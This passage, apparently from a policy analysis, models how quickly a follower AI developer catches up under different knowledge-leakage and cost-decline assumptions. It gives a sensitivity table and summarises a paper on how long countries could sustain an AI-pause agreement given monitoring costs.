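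If we combine this slower trend with MiniMax's proportions, the imitation advantage is 22.6 ÷ 2.25, or about 10, and λ is 0.90. Ignoring both the trend and research costs gives the same figure, so a modeller who uses 0.90 may have the right number by accident. Assuming static costs would still be a mistake, because the model would predict that perfect security keeps small developers out for ever.

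### Reporting a range

Given these uncertainties, a modeller should report results for a range of leakage parameters and check whether the conclusion changes across that range. The parameter and the trend have to change together. In the example, (1 − λ) ÷ *d* must equal 0.10, the observed cost ratio. Varying the trend but keeping λ at 0.61 will produce costs for the follower that contradict the data.

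| Common decline per year | Assumption about methods | λ | Follower's cost after a year with perfect security | Delay for a $10m follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 3× a year, half of it from the leader | 0.77 | $44m | 22 months |
| 3.25 | 2.5× a year, after removing distillation | 0.68 | $31m | 11 months |
| 3.9 | 3× a year | 0.61 | $26m | 8 months |
| 7.8 | 6× a year | 0.22 | $13m | 1.5 months |

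A common decline faster than 10 would make λ negative, which again suggests an error in the inputs.

Some conclusions hold throughout the table. A follower with $10 million always catches up eventually, so a government should prepare for that whatever it believes about leakage. Other conclusions depend on the assumptions, such as whether a security programme is worthwhile. If the programme must delay the follower by at least six months to be worthwhile, the common decline has to be slower than about 4.6 a year, which corresponds to a λ above 0.54. Published estimates of the trend fall on both sides of that figure, so we don't know whether the programme meets this standard. A reader with a better estimate of the trend can compare it with the threshold.

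Gan tests the model in this way. The paper's main question is how long two countries could sustain an agreement to pause AI development. The agreement lasts only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country less than that country gains from the pause. As computing power grows, a cheating follower could catch up faster, so the countries need more monitoring. With a six-month lag, they would be willing to pay for it until month 18.9 if the diffusion share is 81%, but only until month 2.5 if the share is 41%. If the follower relied entirely on its own research, the agreement could never start.
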